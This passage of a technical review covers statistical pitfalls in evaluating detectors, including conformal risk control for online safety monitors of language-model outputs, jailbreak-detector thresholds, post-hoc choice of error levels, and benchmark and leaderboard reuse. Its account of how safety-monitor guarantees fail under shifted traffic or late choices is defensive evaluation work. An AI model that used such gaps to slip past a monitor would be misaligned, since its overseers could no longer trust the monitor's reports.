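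Other features reduce or remove the optimism. If a detector catches 98% of attacks, an evaluation can overstate its TPR by at most two points, and Leeflang saw this ceiling in the simulations as well. If the threshold depends only on harmless prompts, as in the quantile rule in the previous section, the TPR estimate has no optimism, however few attacks there are, because they played no part in choosing the threshold. The estimate is still noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The optimism returns if the evaluator looks at the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and then decides which of these to call the target.

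An unbiased figure can still mislead when TPR rises steeply with FPR. For example, the TPR of Tehabsim and colleagues' detector on one family of jailbreaks jumped at an FPR between 5% and 8%. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, chance alone can put the true FPR anywhere from about 3% to 8%, so an evaluator who followed the quantile rule exactly could end up on either side of that jump. Averaging over many calibration sets would reveal the problem, but a developer deploys only one threshold.

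## Certificates and statistical guarantees when the level is chosen late

A threshold set on 200 harmless prompts can miss its target false-positive rate by several percentage points. A statistical certificate allows for that error in advance by pairing a rule for turning calibration data into a threshold with a proof that the resulting error rate stays below a level α. The proof assumes that researchers fixed α before seeing the results. If they didn't, the guarantee may fail. How badly it fails depends on what they chose late, and some late choices don't weaken the guarantee.

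### From a calibration set to a threshold

Conformal prediction ranks a new case's score among the scores of calibration cases, and risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply risk control to a language model's output while the model is still writing it. Their monitor works like this:

1. A second model, the verifier, reads the output so far at each step and estimates the probability that it is safe. Low scores are therefore the suspicious ones.
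2. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold λ, so only the lowest score in each conversation matters.
3. The developer fixes α, the false-positive rate they will accept.
4. They run the verifier on n safe conversations from the same source as the real traffic and count how many would set off an alarm at each λ. Call that count k(λ).
5. They use the highest λ for which (k(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

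With 200 safe conversations and an α of 5%, the rule tolerates nine false alarms in the calibration set. The "+ 1" treats the next safe conversation as a false alarm before it happens. By the ranking argument in the previous section, that conversation lands in the bottom ten of 201, and so sets off an alarm, with a probability of 10/201, or 4.98%. The exact guarantee is

E[FPR(λ̂)] ≤ α

where λ̂ is the chosen threshold. This is again an average over possible calibration sets: with 200 conversations and nine false alarms, the true FPR exceeds 5% for about 45% of them.

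A developer who wants more can ask for a guarantee that holds for nearly every calibration set:

P(FPR(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the chance that the certificate is wrong. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the FPR at each λ and chooses the highest λ whose bound is below α. At 95% confidence, the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use allows only three false alarms among the 200 conversations, which makes the monitor less sensitive.

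Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on maths solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, and on two sets of harmful text. False alarms stayed within the guaranteed limit throughout. Detection depended on the verifier. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one set but fewer than 80% in the other, where the verifier had not been trained for the task. The certificate covers only false alarms. The same method can certify the rate of missed detections instead, but then it sets no limit on false alarms, which became frequent in the maths experiment when the developer demanded few misses. An evaluator could therefore also choose which error to certify after seeing the results.

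Both guarantees require new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases, but real traffic often comes from a different one. They also average over all safe conversations. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the error rate can be far worse among cases selected based on their results. Even small increases in the error rate affect many cases at scale. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with an FPR of 1% sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day, and one with an FPR of 1.5% sends them 750.

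### Choosing α after the results

Each alarm amounts to a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the conversation is safe, and the p-value is the conversation's rank, counted from the bottom, divided by 201. The monitor rejects the null when p ≤ α.

Suppose the monitor labels each alarm with the strictest level it can, which is "1% level" if p is at most 0.01 and "5% level" if p is between 0.01 and 0.05. Koning (2023) works through this rule in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*. Among safe conversations, 1% set off an alarm with the 1% label and 4% set off one with the 5% label, so the total is still 5%. But only alarms get labels, so the false alarm rate among safe conversations with the 1% label is 100%, a hundred times the stated level.

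Koning measures the damage by dividing the actual error rate by the stated level and averaging over the levels used. A test with α fixed in advance scores at most 1. The two-label rule scores 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8. An analyst who reports each p-value as if it had been the level chosen in advance gets an infinite score, because very small p-values, though rare, add so much to the average.

Choosing the level late can also lead to harmful decisions. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines health officials who could vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, these actions lead to losses of 20, 100 and 500 units. The officials require p-values of at most 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 respectively, so that each action, if it were the only option, would have an expected loss of 1 when the vaccine doesn't work. If they take the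 most drastic action whose threshold the p-value meets, the expected loss is 2.6. In a variant where colleagues propose drastic actions only when the data look strong, it is 3. With more actions to choose from, the expected loss can grow without limit.

An analyst can choose the level late without bad intentions. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst whose binary classifier returns a set of possible labels that should include the right one 95% of the time. Most of the sets turn out to contain both labels, which makes them useless, so the analyst settles for 80%. That is sensible, but the ordinary guarantee doesn't cover a level chosen after seeing the sets.

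### Twenty chances to pass

An evaluator may also keep α fixed and search for something that passes. Suppose the evaluator tests twenty monitors whose true FPRs are all just above the limit, and the test wrongly passes each one 5% of the time. If the tests use separate data, the chance that at least one monitor passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If shared test data gives the results a correlation of 0.75, the chance falls to about 22%.

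Neighbouring thresholds of one monitor classify nearly all conversations the same way, so their results are strongly correlated. Let λ₀ be the lowest threshold whose true FPR is over the limit. Any higher threshold flags every conversation that λ₀ flags, and possibly more, so if a higher threshold passes the test by luck, λ₀ must pass too. The chance that any bad threshold passes is therefore the chance that λ₀ passes, which is 5% however many thresholds the evaluator tries. This is why Schirmer and colleagues can search every λ without correcting for multiple tests.

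The argument holds only for an error rate that moves in one direction as the threshold rises, as FPR does. The share of alarms that are false can move in either direction, because a higher threshold adds both true and false alarms. For such a rate, the chance of a false pass is usually between 5% and 64%, and a guarantee requires one of the repairs below.

### Fresh data and corrections over a grid

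The simplest repair is to choose the level on one set of data and calculate the certificate on another, which requires extra data. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla add that the property that motivated the choice will then hold only approximately, so a level that gave one label per case in the first set will give slightly more or fewer in the second.

*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) uses simulations to compare ways of building intervals that should contain a new observation after using the data to select a model. In the setting where selection did the most harm, intervals based on reused data contained the new value 88.0% of the time. Splitting the data raised this to 89.9% and made the intervals about 1% wider. A correction that kept all the data together raised it to 97.0%, above the target, with intervals 12% wider. In the other four settings, reusing the data did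 no visible harm, with coverage between 89.4% and 90.4%.

When data are too scarce to split, the evaluator can correct for the number of candidates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold on a grid as a separate hypothesis, namely that its true error rate R exceeds α. If R̂ is the error rate measured on n cases and is below α, one valid p-value is

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

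The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates N and certifies those with p ≤ δ/N. Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold shows a 5% error rate on 1,000 cases, which gives a p-value of 0.0067. With δ at 5%, the threshold would pass on its own or as one of seven candidates, but not as one of twenty. The evaluator can then pick any certified threshold for any reason, including how well it did on the same data, because the guarantee covers all the certified thresholds together.

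The correction requires a moderate number of extra cases. Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases, for a 5% false-alarm limit at 95% confidence, rises to 117 if the evaluator compares 20 monitors and to 162 if they compare 200.

Fixed-sequence testing lets the evaluator test each threshold at the full δ. The evaluator ranks the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from the most cautious to the least, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. A false certificate requires the first bad threshold in the sequence to pass, which happens with probability at most δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses this method to scan 200 thresholds for language-model outputs. With Bonferroni, each would have had to pass at δ/200. A poor order can end the search early, because if the second threshold fails, the evaluator never tests a good one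 in tenth place. The guarantee also no longer holds if the evaluator chooses the order after seeing the results.

Some papers correct for the search over thresholds by weakening the guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for removing false claims from the output of models that describe images, tests each threshold at a limit of 0.1. After correcting for the whole grid of thresholds, it guarantees that the rate of false claims is at most 0.170. The certificate is sound, but a reader who remembers the 0.1 will greatly overestimate its strength.

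The practical benefit of these corrections is harder to establish. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, tuned a classifier of clothing images with twelve candidate settings and a 20% limit on errors. Picking the setting with the lowest measured error exceeded the limit in 53% of test runs, against 3% for Learn then Test. But their version of Learn then Test also picks the lowest measured error among the settings that pass. The setting with the lowest measured error overall has the smallest p-value, so it passes whenever any setting does, and the two rules can differ only when none pass. The result therefore supports being willing to certify nothing, but provides little evidence about how to choose between settings. In the one calibration run that Farzaneh and Simeone print in full, both rules pick the same setting.

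### Bounds that hold at every level

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to a grid or an order can use a bound that covers every threshold at once, such as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz limit from the previous section. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla build such bounds into conformal prediction and get the guarantee

P(error rate ≤ α for every α at once) ≥ 1 − δ

where each α has its own threshold. The analyst who moved from 95% to 80% could do so under this guarantee, and could change their mind again the next day.

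Choosing the level late requires a wider margin, and with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz limit most of that margin is unnecessary. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla give a formula for how often the bound fails at one fixed α. For a δ of 10% and an α of 5%, it fails in fewer than one in a million calibration sets. The margin has the same width everywhere, so it is far too cautious at the low error rates that safety classifiers need. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla instead recommend a band by Dümbgen and Wellner, which narrows towards both ends of the score distribution. It takes some simulation to compute, but it makes late choices practical at the low error rates where a developer would want to make them.

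### E-values

All these repairs still need a δ fixed in advance, and all except the bounds for every level need a fixed α too. E-values let the evaluator choose a test's error level last. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null, at odds that give no profit on average if the null is true. A large payout, such as $20, would then be surprising and so counts as evidence against the null. The test rejects the null at level α if e ≥ 1/α.

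To see why α can come late, write 1{e ≥ 1/α} for a quantity that is 1 if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for every α,

1{e ≥ 1/α} / α ≤ e

The left side is either 0 or 1/α, and it is 1/α only when e is at least 1/α. Since e averages at most 1 under the null, so does the left side, even if someone picked α after studying the data. That average is Koning's score, which was 1.8 for the two-label rule. Ordinary p-values can't give this protection because, as *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) explains, it requires 1/p to have a finite average, and for ordinary p-values that average is infinite.

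Koning shows that every test with this guarantee is an e-value test in some form. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that a test must be based on e-values if it allows α to be chosen late and no other test improves on it.

A safe conversation labelled "1% level" is always a false alarm, but the guarantee limits how often this can happen. If 4% of safe conversations set off an alarm at the 5% level, they use up 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 of the allowance, so at most 0.2% can set one off at the 1% level. Koning also considers a stricter requirement, that the error rate match the label at each level separately, and finds that only tests that never reject anything satisfy it. According to *Axioms for validity* (2026), statisticians have not settled whether the average is the right way to extend the usual guarantee.

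E-values also lose power, meaning they detect fewer real effects. Koning compares tests of whether a single measurement comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean 1. At a fixed 5% level, the ordinary test rejects 0 when the measurement is at least 3.14 times as likely under a mean of 1 as under a mean of 0. The e-value test requires it to be at least 20 times as likely, which cuts the chance of detecting the effect from 26% to 0.6%. For an effect three times as large, the chance falls from 91% to 69%, so e-values lose more power when the evidence is weak.

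Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, show what one can buy with it. Their e-value is a new case's score divided by the average of all the scores, its own included:

E = S_{n+1} / [ (S_1 + … + S_{n+1}) / (n + 1) ]

This averages exactly 1 if the new case comes from the same source as the others. They applied it to a classifier of handwritten characters with 62 possible answers. They asked for at most five candidates per image and let the data determine the error level α, instead of fixing α and accepting any number of candidates. For one image, α was 0.07. A review team that can check only a limited number of cases a day might well prefer this order. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops the idea further. The simplest version of the guarantee, that the overall error rate is at most the average α, relies on an approximation that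 works when α doesn't vary much. It held in Gauthier and colleagues' experiments.

With an e-value, α is the only thing the evaluator can choose after seeing the data without losing the guarantee. Grünwald's guarantee requires the evaluator to choose the e-value's formula beforehand, and he notes that for many common problems nobody has yet worked one out. The guarantee also depends on the formula being correct. Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with one based on e-values, whose formula uses a ratio of probabilities that has to be estimated from data. On Mistral's maths solutions, the e-value monitor exceeded its false-alarm limit both when the limit was 5% and when it was 10%.

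### Robustness certificates and the best noise level

A robustness certificate can mislead even when every proof behind it is correct. The main method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. If the top answer comes up with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives that answer for every image within a distance of

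R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and R is the certified radius. If 99% of copies get the same label at a noise level of 0.25, the radius is 0.58. At a noise level of 1, perhaps only 80% would get the same label, but the radius would be 0.84. More noise allows larger radii but makes more images unrecognisable.

The radius that can be certified also has an upper limit. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all the copies agree, the calculation behind Gao's 59 cases doesn't give a p high enough to certify a radius above 3.8σ. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, no radius above 0.95 can therefore be certified.

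The table gives their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one in the column heading. At radius 0, it is ordinary accuracy.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
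| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| Best at each radius | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

Researchers train a separate model for each noise level, so the bottom row combines results from three models. The model that certifies 12% of ordinary images at a radius of 3 classifies only 44% of them correctly, and the one that classifies 67% correctly certifies none at a radius of 1. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think a single model achieved both the 67% and the 12%.

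Choosing the best of three noise levels on the test images also biases the result upward, but by at most about two percentage points with the 500 images that Cohen and colleagues used. The 23-point gap between 67% and 44% comes from selective reporting, and more test images would not shrink it.

If a developer built the classifier in the bottom row by letting software pick the noise level σ for each image, these certificates would not cover it. The proof assumes the same σ for every image within the radius, but software that picks σ by looking at the image might pick a different one after an attacker's small change.

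Cohen and colleagues published the results for every noise level, and their summary of the best results gave the noise level and ordinary accuracy for each one. Later papers also report the best model at each radius, some more carefully than others. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) list each model's ordinary accuracy beside its certified accuracy. Their best model at a radius of 0.5 has an ordinary accuracy of 83%, and their best at a radius of 3 has one of 60%, so readers can at least tell that these are different models. A developer who decides beforehand which radius matters needs only one noise level, and can report that model's results at every radius.

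## Benchmark studies in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared data sets with a fixed test set and known answers. Many researchers in biometrics, anomaly detection and graph learning used those answers to set thresholds, and critics later found that the effect on results varied a lot. In biometrics the ranking of two systems reversed, in anomaly detection random noise had scored as well as serious methods, and in graph learning the scores hardly changed once researchers chose thresholds properly. Other studies have examined the effects of a whole field reusing the same test set for years.

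### Biometrics

A speaker-verification system scores how closely a voice matches the person the speaker claims to be. It can accept an impostor or reject the real person, and raising the threshold reduces the first error at the cost of the second. Researchers often compared systems by their equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the two rates match, and they found that threshold on the test set. Bengio and Mariéthoz (2004), in *The Expected Performance Curve*, objected that the systems in such a comparison cannot all reach the stated error rates at once, and proposed a different curve. Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller (2005), in *The Expected Performance Curve*, a follow-up paper, give the procedure for two-class problems in general:

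1. Pick a weight α between 0 and 1 for false acceptances (FAR), leaving 1 − α for false rejections (FRR).
2. On a development set, find the threshold that minimises α·FAR + (1 − α)·FRR.
3. Apply that threshold to the test set and record the average of the two error rates.
4. Repeat for other values of α and plot the results.

Every point on this curve is a result that could be obtained without seeing the test answers. On one real speaker-verification task, model B appeared to beat model A at every point of the ordinary curve, but A had the lower error when thresholds came from a separate validation set. Bengio and colleagues saw such reversals several times, in person authentication and in sorting texts by topic, but they show this one only as a graph.

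A small shift in scores can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose real speakers score on average 2 standard deviations above impostors under model A and 2.2 under model B, which gives equal error rates of 15.9% and 13.6%. If B's scores all drift up by half a standard deviation between the development set and the test set, B accepts 27.4% of impostors and rejects 5.5% of real speakers. Its average error is then 16.5%, worse than A's, although its curve is still better everywhere. This is a transfer gap, so a larger test set would not have revealed it. AUROC doesn't reveal it either because, as Bengio and colleagues show, it is a rescaled version of the average error one gets by setting every threshold on the test set.

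Biometrics researchers did adopt the distinction. BEAT's *Description of Metrics For the Evaluation of Biometric Performance*, written for a shared testing platform, lists two variants of each task, one with performance assessed a priori and one a posteriori.

### Anomaly detection in time series

Engineers use anomaly detectors to watch sensor readings from water plants, servers and spacecraft. The detector scores every moment, and papers usually report the F1 score:

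F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In anomaly detection, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged moments that are anomalous) with recall, also called TPR (the share of anomalous moments that are flagged). F1 depends on the threshold, and researchers have usually tried every threshold on the test set and reported the highest F1. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes this figure as the upper limit under perfect tuning. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also uses it, but calls it "not applicable in practice" because it requires the test labels.

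Searching for the best threshold does little by itself to raise the F1 of a detector with no skill. On a long series of random scores, the best threshold is one that flags everything, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of anomalous moments. In WADI, a data set from a water-distribution system, 5.76% of moments are anomalous, so this F1 is 0.109, the same as Garg and colleagues measured for a random detector.

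The problem came from combining the search with point adjustment, a rule that gives a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any moment of it. Garg and colleagues compared the random detector with their best real detector, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal readings and scores each moment by how poorly it reproduces the readings.

| Data set | Random, plain F1 | Autoencoder, plain F1 | Random, adjusted F1 | Autoencoder, adjusted F1 |
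| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.089 | 0.453 | 0.917 | 0.869 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.109 | 0.354 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| SKAB (water circulation) | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.082 | 0.435 | 0.759 | 0.972 |

On WADI, the random detector's best threshold flagged only 0.17% of readings, about 290 of 172,801. The longest anomaly lasts 29 minutes, or 1,740 readings, so it has a 95% chance of containing at least one random flag. A single flag there makes all 1,740 readings count as true positives, while each false alarm counts as only one false positive.

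*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) found the same jump, from 0.109 to 0.965 on WADI, again using the best threshold for each score. It proposed giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. Garg and colleagues combine precision over individual time points with recall over whole anomalous events. On WADI, the random detector has a composite score of 0.132 and the autoencoder 0.530. A survey, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), treats it as established that point adjustment inflates scores.

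A real detector's gain from the threshold search is harder to isolate. Garg and colleagues also scored the autoencoder with a rule that flags exactly as many moments as are anomalous. Averaged over seven data sets, its composite score was 0.69 at the best threshold and 0.55 under this rule. The gap was 0.03 or less on three of the data sets but 0.20 to 0.33 on the three made up of many separate machines or spacecraft channels. The spacecraft series average about 1.3 anomalies each, and a threshold can fit a single anomaly very closely. But optimism can't explain the whole gap, because the counting rule tends to flag too many moments for this metric. Like the threshold search, the rule also uses the test labels, in its case to set the number of flags.

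Researchers can also raise a detector's F1 without changing its TPR or FPR. *Anomaly Detection* (Fourure, Javaid and colleagues, 2021) describes a practice in which researchers train on normal data only, move the leftover training anomalies into the test set, and set the threshold from the test set's anomaly rate. For a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, on data with 5% anomalies, an ordinary test set gives an F1 of 0.58. If researchers train on 80% of the data and move its anomalies into the test set, the test set becomes 21% anomalous and F1 rises to 0.80. Fourure and colleagues' corrected procedure sets the threshold on the training data and discards those anomalies. They add that when precision, recall and F1 are all equal, the number of flags equals the number of anomalies, and it is safe to assume that the threshold came from the true anomaly rate.

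Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports best F1 as a standard protocol, on the grounds that it compares the quality of the scores without the effect of a badly chosen threshold. That is a fair aim, but the biometric reversals show that better scores don't guarantee a better system. *Generalist Representation, Specialist Detection* (2026) searches separately for each method, series and metric, but labels the results "oracle-threshold" and warns against reading them as operational performance. *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) uses best F1 only to diagnose a detector. The best F1 is 0.244, so no fixed threshold could have produced good results from that detector's scores. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis from the gap between achieved and best F1, but on one data set the achieved figure (0.641) exceeds the supposed maximum (0.527), because only the achieved figure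 includes point adjustment. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) follows the corrected procedure, choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data and then applying it to the test set.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, note that benchmarks for detecting images unfamiliar to a classifier often set a new threshold for each data set of unfamiliar images. A deployed detector has one threshold and no way to tell which data set its next image resembles. The researchers recommend tuning one threshold on familiar images, or on unfamiliar images kept out of the final test, and using it for every data set.

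### Graph learning

Methods for graph representation learning turn each node of a network, such as a person in a social network, into a list of numbers. Researchers test these lists by training a classifier to predict each node's labels from them, for instance the groups a person belongs to. A node can have several labels, so researchers need a way to decide how many to predict. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers*, found that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of papers used the number of labels given in the test answers.

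Chih-Jen Lin, one of the researchers, gives an example in a talk, *On the "Rough Use" of Machine Learning Techniques* (2026). A node has labels 3 and 5, and the classifier's scores for all five possible labels are negative. With the usual cutoff of zero, the classifier predicts no labels. If it is given the number of labels, two, it predicts the two with the highest scores, 3 and 4, and gets one right.

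The corrected procedure sets a separate threshold for each label by cross-validation on the training data. Lin reports macro-F1, the average F1 across labels, for three methods of representing a graph.

| How the classifier picks labels | DeepWalk | Node2vec | LINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of true labels known | 0.304 | 0.306 | 0.258 |
| Cutoff of zero for every label | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.128 |
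| Tuned threshold for each label | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.264 |

With tuned thresholds, the scores are within 0.006 of the unrealistic ones, with LINE's slightly higher, and the ranking is unchanged. The published comparisons may therefore have been sound, but any of these classifiers deployed with a cutoff of zero would have scored at least a third lower than reported. Lin thinks the practice lasted mainly because researchers copied earlier papers, sometimes while admitting that the setting was unrealistic, and because thresholding was considered difficult.

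Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 can give poor results when a label is rare. Suppose the validation data has two true cases. A sensible threshold that misses both has an F1 of zero, while a very low one that finds one of them, along with 1,000 false positives, has an F1 of 0.002. Maximizing F1 therefore selects the very low threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with monitors that reject an image classifier's unsafe predictions. When they tuned thresholds on F1, the monitor rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments. They attribute this to class imbalance, and tried both rebalancing the data and replacing F1 with the geometric mean of true positive rate and specificity. Keeping the test labels out of the choice of threshold is necessary, but a poor selection rule can still produce a bad threshold.

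### Years of work on one test set

Researchers who set every threshold properly can still overfit a test set by reusing it. By 2019, image-recognition researchers had been reporting results on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on them. If the field had overfitted the old test sets, newer models' gains over older ones should have been smaller on the new images.

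When Recht and colleagues tested models on new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The researchers concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old scores were inflated.

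The threshold for including pictures in a new ImageNet test set also affected measured accuracy. Crowd workers had judged whether each candidate picture showed its supposed object, and the researchers selected pictures by the share of workers who agreed that it did. Accuracy fell by about 12 points when they matched the original test set's agreement rates, fell by about 3 when they required at least 70% agreement, and rose by about 2 when they took the pictures with the highest agreement. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then showed that noise in the agreement rates had biased the matching. After correction for this noise, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A drop in accuracy on a new test set therefore doesn't by itself prove overfitting to the old one.

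Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest and keeps another part for the final ranking. Both parts usually come from the same source, so the study avoided the problem of matching a new test set to the original. Although entrants submitted repeatedly, the two sets of scores agreed closely in most competitions, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

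### Why reuse did so little harm

In theory, reusing a test set can make reported accuracy much higher than true accuracy. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard for a two-class problem. The attacker submits random guesses, notes which submissions score above 50%, and combines the guesses according to their scores. The table gives the expected results for a version that inverts every submission scoring below 50% and then takes a majority vote. The true accuracy is always 50%.

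| Test cases | Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the combined vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51.3% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 59% | 71% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 61% | 96% |

Picking the best submission is a best-of-K search, and its gain levels off quickly. The vote is adaptive, meaning each reported score shapes the next submission. Its gain keeps growing with the number of submissions.

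Unlike this attacker, ordinary researchers submit models they expect to work, and the improvements they keep are often large compared with the noise. Their models also make similar mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree with one another far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such agreement limits overfitting. The test sets were also large. For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard error on ImageNet's 50,000 test images is 0.2 percentage points, so even the best of 1,000 equally good and unrelated models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy.

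An organiser can also limit what each submission reveals. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the attack above, nearly all the random submissions would return the same number, so the attacker couldn't tell which to invert. The reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) compares each result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. The analyst sees only the training result if the two roughly agree, and otherwise sees the held-out result with random noise added. Both methods let people use one test set many more times, but they give less precise feedback.

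### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asking which is better. The votes determine each model's score, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Kaggle entrants can't withdraw a bad final score in this way. The paper reports that Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. It found none from academic labs.

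Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of submitting several variants and keeping the best score. They first submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points each. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily arise by chance, so a developer can raise its score by submitting more variants, even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good variants each had a margin of error of 21 points, the highest scorer would be overrated by about 22 points on average. That corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, a small difference in quality but enough to pass several rivals.

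Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but their figures conflict. They write in one passage that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Part of the gain is real, because the simulated variants also differ in true quality and the company has found the version that users like best. The best score becomes misleading when readers compare it with a rival's single attempt, or when the company releases a different version. According to Singh and colleagues, the site did not guarantee that the ranked model was the one available to customers.

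Companies could also train their models on data from the Arena. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The conflict of interest matters little for their experiment with identical copies because that experiment is so simple.

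A language model's training data can also include the test questions, which researchers call contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a popular maths benchmark. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. As with ImageNet, some scores on the old benchmark were too high, but it still had some use.

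### When the reassurance applies

The metric also affects how much a developer can gain by hiding runs. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave random detectors repeated attempts on 250 time series and counted how often the best attempt reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. Under AUROC, this happened on 4% of series with one attempt and 60% with 41 attempts. Under the area under the precision–recall curve, the figures were 2% and 8%. Each series has a single short anomaly, so the AUROC of random scores varies widely around 0.5, while their precision usually stays near the share of anomalous moments, typically 0.34%. However, Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who had to report one random seed for all 250 would gain much less, because lucky and unlucky results would mostly cancel out.

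ImageNet and Kaggle provide good evidence that the worry about test reuse is overstated, but their test sets were mostly large and researchers could check the scores on other data. A private safety evaluation may have neither a large test set nor other data to check against. A developer who reported the best score from 27 equally good variants with unrelated errors would overstate accuracy by about 0.4 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images. In the earlier example of 200 attacks, the excess would be nearly 6 points. Both figures would be smaller if the variants made similar mistakes, but an outsider who sees only the best score can't tell how much smaller.

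## Safety classifiers tested at a threshold fixed beforehand

A direct way to check a safety classifier is to fix its threshold first and then run it on data that wasn't used to choose the threshold. Several researchers did this in 2026. The false positive rate stayed close to its target on new data from the same source as the data used to set the threshold, so the original estimate was only slightly optimistic. But on data from a different source, the rate was often two to five times the target, and sometimes much higher.

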